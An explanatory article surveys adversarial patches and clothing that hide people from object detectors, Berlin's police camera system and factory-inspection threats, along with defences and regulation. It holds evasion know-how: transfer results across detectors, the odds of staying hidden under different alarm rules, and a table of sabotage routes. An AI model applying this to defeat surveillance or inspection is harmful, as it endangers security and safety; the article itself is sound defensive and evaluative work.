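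In a physical test with a printed Thys patch about 30 cm square, DisPatch lowered the attack success rate indoors from 99% to 20% for YOLOv3 and from 42% to 2% for Faster R-CNN. These rates depend on an unusually high confidence threshold of 0.9, so a person detected with 0.85 confidence counted as hidden.

DisPatch takes 0.32 seconds per image on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, so an hour of video at 25 frames per second would take eight hours to process. PAD needs more than a minute per image. Ma and colleagues recommend DisPatch mainly for reviewing recorded footage, for instance when investigators are looking for a suspect.

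### Attack, retrain, repeat

Since adversarial training did best against clothing, a defender might retrain the detector every time someone finds a new pattern. Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026) tried this on YOLOv10, a 2024 detector, in *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*. They made a patch for the ordinary detector, retrained the detector on images containing it, made a new patch for the retrained detector, and so on for five rounds of retraining.

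The retraining hardly affected performance on clean images. AP was 0.59 before and 0.58 or 0.59 afterwards, on a scale from 0 to 1 and with stricter overlap requirements than in the other studies. Adversarial training had lowered Liu and colleagues' clean-image score by 8.8 points out of 100, but their attack made a separate patch for each image, while Bayer and colleagues pasted a ready-made patch onto about a quarter of the people.

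Bayer and colleagues used plain grey patches as the control, which lowered the original detector's AP to 0.52. They then measured how much further AP fell with new adversarial patches that the detectors had not trained on. In the simplest version of the experiment, each detector trained on only the latest patch. AP with the new patches was on average 0.10 lower than with grey patches, and at worst 0.16 lower.

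Training on three new patches per round helped, but the detectors became worse at resisting older ones. For example, a detector trained on the round-two patches did worse against those from round one than its predecessor had. Keeping all the earlier patches in the training set solved this. Even so, the retrained detectors recovered only part of the accuracy they had lost, and Bayer and colleagues concluded that adversarial training alone is not enough.

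The loss for someone wearing a patch is probably larger than these averages, because only about half the people in the test images had one. The patches were also digital and fairly small. Their sides were half as long as the shorter side of the person's box, so a patch would cover about 8% of the box for the same tall, narrow person as before. The experiment did not include retraining a detector on full outfits, which would presumably be harder to learn to resist.

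Five rounds are too few to show whether the defender eventually catches up. Each patch took about three and a half hours to make on a high-end consumer graphics card, which kept Bayer and colleagues from running many more.

### Detectors the attacker has not seen

Retraining a detector may also help an attacker who gets hold of it to design better patches for other people's cameras. Bayer and colleagues tested their patches on 21 ordinary detectors from the YOLOv9 to YOLOv12 families, none of which they had used to make the patches. When each round of retraining included all the earlier patches, later patches tended to do more damage to these detectors, though the trend was uneven. When each round included only the latest patches, the patches were strongest in the second round and then weakened.

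Bagley and colleagues found that how well a patch transferred depended heavily on the target detector. They built patches from up to 4,000 small areas of uniform colour, which should survive better than fine detail when the camera is far away. They trained the patches on YOLOv2 and tested them on INRIA images with other detectors. One patch lowered the AP of the smallest version of YOLOv5 to 27.5, but AP rose steadily with model size, to 78.3 for the largest version. A patch of random noise lowered the largest version's AP to 88.4, so the design accounted for only about 10 points. AP was 68.9 for Faster R-CNN and 48.9 for DETR, a transformer-based detector.

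The physical tests were less successful. In the laboratory, Bagley and colleagues displayed patches on a screen in front of life-size cardboard figures, at distances of 2 to 9 metres. Against YOLOv2, the new patches generally worked better than the Thys patch. With real people, the new patches usually failed when the wearer moved them off-centre or rotated them. The team also ran physical tests on detectors that the patches had not been trained against, but wrote that the results "were not good enough to be reported". Published success rates may leave out other failures of this kind.

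Yan and colleagues report much stronger transfer for TriPatch, which they released in April 2026. The patch is trained to lower the detector's confidence, move its boxes away from the person, and interfere with the step that merges overlapping boxes. They made patches for eight detectors, including YOLOv8 and YOLOv9, and tried each patch on all eight. AP was below 45 for every combination on INRIA and below 30 on COCO. Their table headings and text are inconsistent about which detector was used for training and which was the target, but these upper limits hold either way.

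Differences in test setup may explain part of the contrast with the results of Bagley and colleagues. Three of the papers discussed here tested versions of the Thys patch against YOLOv2 on INRIA images. Guesmi and colleagues measured an AP of 2.1, Yan and colleagues 5.7, and Bagley and colleagues 25.0. Because results for the same attack can differ this much, a low AP for a new patch does not prove that it transfers better than a patch from another paper. Yan and colleagues also report no results for a plain or random patch, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from covering part of the body.

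Their physical test used a printed 24 × 24 cm patch, with 20 trials at each combination of three distances and three angles. The greatest distance, which they describe as "far-range", was 1.5 metres. They report high success rates but do not compare detectors, so the test provides no evidence that the attack transfers between detectors in physical settings.

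## What the tests mean for working cameras and production lines in 2026

Unlike researchers, who know which model they are attacking, the public seldom knows which model a security camera uses. This uncertainty applies to Digital Camouflage, a shirt by the Berlin artist Simon Weckert that attracted press coverage in August and September 2026. The project began in 2025, according to NDTV's *German Designer Creates $77 Shirt That Tricks AI Into Ignoring You*. Weckert presents the current version as a response to the AI video surveillance that Berlin's police have since introduced at Kottbusser Tor, a busy square in the Kreuzberg district.

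### A shirt that works on YOLO

In *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras*, Koebler (2026) describes standing in front of a camera connected to a version of YOLO. A green box labelled "person" appeared around him on a screen. The box disappeared when he held the shirt in front of his body and came back when he took the shirt away. taz's *KI-Videoüberwachung in Berlin* reports a similar demonstration by Weckert himself. With his newer pattern, which looks like a heap of apples, the software detected apples but no person.

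In both demonstrations, someone held the shirt up in front of the body, much as Thys and colleagues held their cardboard patch. Hiding a person this way is easier than hiding someone who is wearing the shirt and walking. Weckert has also published a video in which the software draws boxes around passers-by but not around the wearer. He gives no success rate, distance or YOLO version, and does not compare the shirt with an ordinary one in equally bright colours.

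Weckert (2026) explains in *Digital Camouflage* that he trained the shirt's pattern with the open-source software behind AdvTexture, the repeating pattern from 2022. He says the shirt is not a tool for evading the police or a promise of anonymity, and accepts that no pattern can defeat every system. He also told Koebler that he could not claim the shirt works on the cameras at Kottbusser Tor.

### What the police software looks for

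The police presented their system in late October 2026 and planned to test it around the clock for four weeks from early November. Berliner Zeitung's *KI-Kameras am Kottbusser Tor* describes 30 cameras at 15 locations, with software trained to recognise punches, kicks and people lying on the ground. Meier (2026), in *Berlin startet Verhaltensscanner im öffentlichen Raum*, explains that the software lays a stick figure over each person and turns the figure's movements into numbers, which it compares with training data. If an assault or a person on the ground seems likely enough, an alarm sounds at the police station.

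Weckert's website says that the manufacturer is secret, but the police have since named the contractor. *Adesso SE baut Verhaltensscanner für die Polizei*, a report by the news site netzpolitik.org, identifies it as Adesso, a German IT company that part-owns the video-analysis firm Staige. Another netzpolitik.org report, *Kreisverkehr der Kontrolle*, adds that much of the training material consists of AI-generated scenes. Outsiders cannot tell from these details how the model works or how often it misses a fight.

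The police also say that the software does not register clothing, presumably meaning that it keeps no record of what people wear. It still has to find arms and legs, and clothes cover most of them. Some programs that draw stick figures first run a person detector, then look for joints inside the box around each person. If Berlin's software works this way, clothing that hides the wearer from the detector would leave the software with no box to search. Other programs search the whole image for joints and then connect them, and a shirt designed to fool YOLO might have little effect on those.

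Even a shirt that worked might not prevent an alarm during a fight, because the software could still recognise the movements of an opponent in ordinary clothes. The shirt could also put its wearer at risk, because the software might not raise the alarm if they collapsed.

The shirt does not hide the wearer's face either. taz's *KI-Videoüberwachung in Kreuzberg* reports that officers see clear video instead of stick figures when the alarm sounds. The police keep the recordings for about a month, and Meier notes that they may also use the footage for facial recognition if they need it as evidence.

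According to *Jetzt beginnt die automatisierte Überwachung*, the police use two camera models advertised as 8K, which usually means images about 7,680 pixels wide. A sharper image might let a pattern work beyond the 7 metres at which Xu and colleagues' T-shirt failed. But detection software often shrinks images before analysing them. If it reduced the image width to 640 pixels, a pattern 240 pixels across would shrink to 20.

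Behaviour recognition also makes mistakes when nobody is attacking it. In Hamburg, a system built by a different developer raised about 1,400 alerts in two months, and the police considered only 11 of them relevant. It also missed a brawl, so if the Berlin system missed a fight, an operator could not assume that someone's clothing caused the error.

### Protest or security weakness?

The shirt can serve as a protest even if it does not work on the police cameras. Weckert describes it as a visible sign that not everyone consents to being read by machines, so the conspicuous pattern helps. Rachele Didero, who founded a label that makes similar clothing, similarly argues in The Week's *Adversarial clothing could be the new trend* that people can refuse cookies on a website but cannot opt out of cameras in the street.

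Weckert's criticism of untested surveillance is also sound whether or not the shirt works. The police confirmed to taz that they plan no independent evaluation. A provisional coalition agreement provides for an evaluation in 2028, but the police would carry it out themselves, according to Meier. Weckert goes too far when he writes that systems nobody can publicly test "can be undone by a piece of fabric". His evidence is only for YOLO, as his disclaimer acknowledges.

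Anyone who runs a person detector, particularly a standard YOLO model, has good reason to test it after this demonstration. Berlin's public transport company, BVG, has cameras at Kottbusser Tor and other underground stations that detect trespassers in tunnels and on the tracks. These are a closer parallel to YOLO than the police system at Kottbusser Tor. In July 2026, The Berliner's *BVG Plans to Expand AI Surveillance Cameras* reported 80 such cameras at 16 stations. The system has to detect a person to raise an alarm, so a pattern that hid the person would defeat it. Weckert's tests on YOLO do not show whether his shirt would do this.

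Keeping the model secret makes white-box attacks harder, which is a legitimate reason not to publish it. But an independent laboratory could test the system under a confidentiality agreement and publish only the error rates. This would answer much of Weckert's criticism without giving attackers a copy of the model.

### From one frame to thirty

Most tests of adversarial clothing count single frames, but a camera keeps filming. If a pattern hides the wearer in a share p of frames, and each frame is independent of the others, the probability of staying hidden for n frames is

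P = pⁿ

At 30 frames per second, a detector has 30 chances to spot a person in each second of video. Zhang and colleagues' outfit hid its wearer in 96% of frames without a defence and in at least 65% with one. If frames are independent, the probability of staying hidden for a full second is 0.96³⁰, or about 29%, at the 96% rate and about 1 in 400,000 at the 65% rate.

This assumes that a single detection sets off the alarm, so the alarm would also go off whenever the detector briefly mistook a shadow for a person. To avoid such false alarms, an operator could require three detections in a row. The table shows the probability of staying hidden for 30 frames under both rules.

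| Alarm rule | Pattern works in 96% of frames | Pattern works in 65% of frames |
|---|---|---|
| One detection | 29% | 0.0002% |
| Three detections in a row | 99.8% | 41% |

The stricter rule restores much of the advantage that attackers lose against video, so the operator has to consider both false alarms and adversarial clothing when setting it.

Neighbouring frames of real video are very similar, so none of these figures is a forecast. If all 30 frames were identical, the pattern would work in all of them or in none, and the probability of staying hidden would be 96% or 65% under either rule. Real footage falls somewhere in between. The outfits worked worst from the side, so a wearer might stay hidden for several seconds while walking straight towards a camera, then be detected after turning a corner.

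*Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion* (2025) tracks a detector's confidence through a walking sequence of 327 frames, or about 11 seconds at 30 frames per second. With AdvTexture, confidence swung repeatedly between low and high, so an alarm that needed only one detection would probably have gone off. With the paper's own pattern, confidence stayed near zero throughout. This is one sequence, presented by the inventors of the more successful pattern, but it suggests that a defender can't count on every pattern failing at some point.

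### Tracking, other angles and infrared

Many surveillance systems also use a tracker, which links a person's boxes from frame to frame and predicts where the next one should be. Trackers often need several detections before they start following someone, but can then tolerate a gap. If a tracker keeps a lost person on its list for 30 frames, and the detector finds that person in only 4% of frames, there is still a 71% chance of finding them again in that time, assuming frames are independent. Adversarial clothing is therefore more useful to someone who enters the scene wearing it than to someone who puts it on in view of the camera.

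*Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* (2026), a review, argues that surveillance systems need their own tests because they combine detection with tracking and identity matching between views, and often use thermal cameras. The review also cites attacks on systems that track several people at once, so adding a tracker does not make a system safe.

A second camera helps most if it films from a different side. Suppose a pattern hides the wearer from one camera 90% of the time and from a side camera 50% of the time. If the two cameras fail independently, the wearer is hidden from both only 45% of the time. A shirt held up in front of the body would not hide a person from a camera behind them. Staige reportedly claims that its software can follow people from one camera to the next. If so, one clear view might be enough to find someone in the others. The police describe the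 Berlin system as recognising only movement patterns, so it may not use this function.

Thermal cameras record heat instead of visible light. Printed cloth has much the same temperature whatever its colours, so an ordinary adversarial shirt should have little effect on a thermal camera. But the review also lists thermally activated clothing and attacks that work on visible and infrared cameras together. An operator who adds a thermal camera has to choose how to combine its results with those of the visible-light camera. If either camera can set off the alarm, there will be fewer misses but more false alarms.

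*Report on adversarial, context-aware and anomaly detection techniques* (Pikoulis, Mavrokefalidis and Lalos, 2026) presents similar ideas from GuardAI, an EU-funded project mainly concerned with vehicles and drones. One is to switch to infrared when the visible image is unreliable. Another is to compare a detector's boxes with the output of a second model that labels every pixel. Like DetectorGuard, this could reveal a person the detector has missed. The report is an initial version, and a camera on a moving drone faces different conditions from one on a wall, so operators of fixed cameras would have to test these ideas themselves.

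### Why attack a factory camera?

Anyone who can reach a factory's products, inspection equipment or network usually has simpler ways to do damage than an adversarial example.

| Attacker | Possible attack on inspection | Simpler sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Worker on the line | Hide a defect before the product reaches the camera | Put a rejected product back on the line after inspection |
| Engineer with server access | Alter images, or corrupt the training data | Raise the reject threshold or change the result |
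| Parts supplier | Add a pattern that makes the model miss a defect | Mix a few bad parts into a good delivery |
| Software supplier | Build a hidden weakness into the model | Send a faulty update |
| Network intruder | Alter images on their way to the model | Replay an old image of a good product, or stop the line |

An intruder who controls only a camera would find it easier to replay an old image than to design an adversarial one. A replay would also pass any check for signs of manipulation in the image, because the image is genuine. Adversarial examples make more sense for a dishonest parts supplier, who has a motive to get bad parts accepted but normally has no access to the customer's server.

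Attackers can also get in through a supplier. *Adesso SE baut Verhaltensscanner für die Polizei* reports that intruders were active in Adesso's IT systems from mid-2022 to early 2023 and installed manipulated components. The intrusion was not an attack with adversarial examples, and the article doesn't connect it to camera software. But someone with similar access to a supplier of inspection or surveillance software might be able to copy a model or tamper with an update.

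### Safeguards around the model

A factory can protect images on their way from the camera to the model without knowing what an attack looks like. The camera calculates a short code from the image and a secret key:

code = MAC(key, image, camera number, frame number, time)

MAC stands for message authentication code. The server, which has the same key, repeats the calculation and rejects the image if the codes differ. Changing one pixel by one brightness level would almost certainly produce a different code, so the server can detect even changes too small for the attack checks described earlier. It can detect a replayed image from the frame number and time. The method does not protect against an attacker who controls the camera or the server, or who changes the product itself.

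ISAGCA's *Defending Against Adversarial AI Attacks on Machine Vision Systems*, a guest article for an industrial cybersecurity alliance, recommends that factories calculate a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, for each set of images and keep the originals on storage that nobody can overwrite. This is mainly meant to reveal tampering before the factory trains a model on the images. An ordinary hash needs no secret key, so an attacker who can replace both the images and their hash can avoid detection.

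The article also recommends putting inspection cameras and their servers on a separate network and limiting access to people who need it. These measures also protect against simpler sabotage. Its suggestion to compress, crop or slightly blur images at random is less convincing. In Liu and colleagues' tests, JPEG compression lost most of its benefit when the attack was designed to account for it, and blurring can remove a fine scratch along with the attack.

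A second sensor can help if it measures something that the defect changes. ISAGCA suggests comparing the camera's result with torque, pressure, barcode or radio-tag readings and sending any mismatch to a person. A barcode can show that a product is the wrong part, but not that it is scratched. An electrical test could catch a broken connection on a circuit board even if the camera missed it. ISAGCA also claims that fooling two or three sources at once is "exponentially harder", but this is true only if the sources do not share a weakness. Two cameras that send images to the same server add little protection against an attacker who controls it.

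People can also check a random sample of the products that passed. If they inspect a share f, and the attacker gets k defective products past the camera, the probability of finding at least one is approximately

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If inspectors check 1% of products, they have a 10% chance of catching an attack that lets through 10 defective products and a 95% chance of catching one that lets through 300. Sampling is therefore a good way to reveal a long campaign, but it is unlikely to stop a single dangerous part. Inspectors should look at the products as well as the stored images. A person could still see a scratch in an image with small adversarial changes, but not in a replayed image, which shows a different, undamaged product.

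Security operators need a similar sample, because the software raises no alarm when it misses something. At the Kottbusser Tor police station, the alarm screen stays dark until the software reports a detection. Officers could estimate the miss rate by reviewing random stretches of video without alarms, which might also reveal people in patterned clothing.

Before accepting a system, the buyer can also test it with known patterns. ISAGCA recommends sending parts with printed patterns along the production line while varying the light, speed and camera angle. In a similar test for security cameras, people in patterned clothes could walk past at different distances, then repeat the walk in ordinary bright clothes as a control. A system that resists the known patterns may still be fooled by new ones.

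### What the law and official guidance ask

The EU's AI Act mentions adversarial examples by name. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to both adversarial examples and attempts to corrupt the training data. The article does not specify a test or a maximum success rate for attacks.

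It also covers fewer cameras than its wording might suggest. The high-risk category includes remote biometric identification, certain police uses, and AI used as a safety component in regulated products such as lifts. A camera that checks shavers for scratches would normally fall outside it, as would a person detector that only raises an intrusion alarm. The system at Kottbusser Tor is harder to classify, because it analyses people's movements for the police but, according to the police, does not identify anyone. Searching the recordings for a suspect's face would come much closer to the biometric uses the law lists.

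The high-risk requirements do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

NIST's 2025 guidance is voluntary. For attacks on a finished model, it discusses adversarial training, formal verification (mathematical proof that a model resists certain changes) and randomised smoothing, which averages a model's output over many noisy copies of an input. It warns that these defences can reduce accuracy or require much more computation. Like Article 15, the guidance sets no pass mark for a security camera or an inspection line. A buyer can write a pass mark into the purchase contract, such as a maximum miss rate for people in patterned clothing at the distances where the cameras will film them.
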